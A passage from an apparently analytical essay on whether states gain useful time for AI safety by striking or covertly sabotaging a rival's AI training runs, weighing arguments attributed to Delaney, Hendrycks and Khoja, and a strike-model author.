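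Their analysis is political, but the expected delay somewhat supports the same conclusion. A state that already has a monopoly extends it with every month of delay it causes. A follower trying to prevent a monopoly could delay the leader by three months, but the leader might still gain the monopoly first. An attack to preserve a monopoly would gain the most time if the leader had also kept its models private.

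### What the extra time is good for

The strike model's author argues that time gained by force is of low quality. A country that attacks for its own security shows its rival that it is an immediate threat, so if the rival still wins, it is much less likely to treat the attacker generously. The attacker then spends the extra years in a race it will probably lose, or tries to force inspections on a country that has strong reasons to evade them.

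The argument is similar for an attacker that wants more time to make AI safe. The victim would probably scatter its most advanced projects among protected sites, put the military or intelligence services in charge, and concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker. Outside safety researchers would presumably see less of the work. The developer might also cut safety testing to recover lost time. If a three-month delay led it to skip two months of testing planned for after training, the model would go into use one month late and without that testing.

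Delaney argues that if researchers have almost no chance of making superintelligence safe without a major pause, forcing the United States to slow down could be worth some strikes and some risk of escalation. But the good outcome Delaney describes is a long slowdown that both countries negotiate, and destroying a single run gains only a few months of delay.

The two sides could still use those months to start talks. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an early, limited attack can show a rival it has crossed a line when other communication has failed, and that pressure can get reluctant states to accept inspection. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI development, which would make a deal easier for the United States to accept. Both arguments hold even if an agreement takes longer than three months, but they depend on the victim responding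 by negotiating. The strike model's author expects it to respond with secrecy and a faster race.

The time gained for safety work also depends on what the follower does. If the follower is four months behind and keeps going, the world gets at most four extra months before somebody reaches the capability, even if the sabotage delays the leader for years. To gain more time, the attacker and any other developers close behind have to stop or slow their own projects too.

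Whether the victim knows about the attack may affect how well it uses the time. The argument about low-quality time concerns missile strikes, and its author thinks the threat of cyberattacks or economic sanctions might still deter states. A developer that mistook covert sabotage for an ordinary fault would have no new reason to hide its work or hand it to the military, so its safety staff could carry on much as before, but the developer would also have no reason to negotiate.
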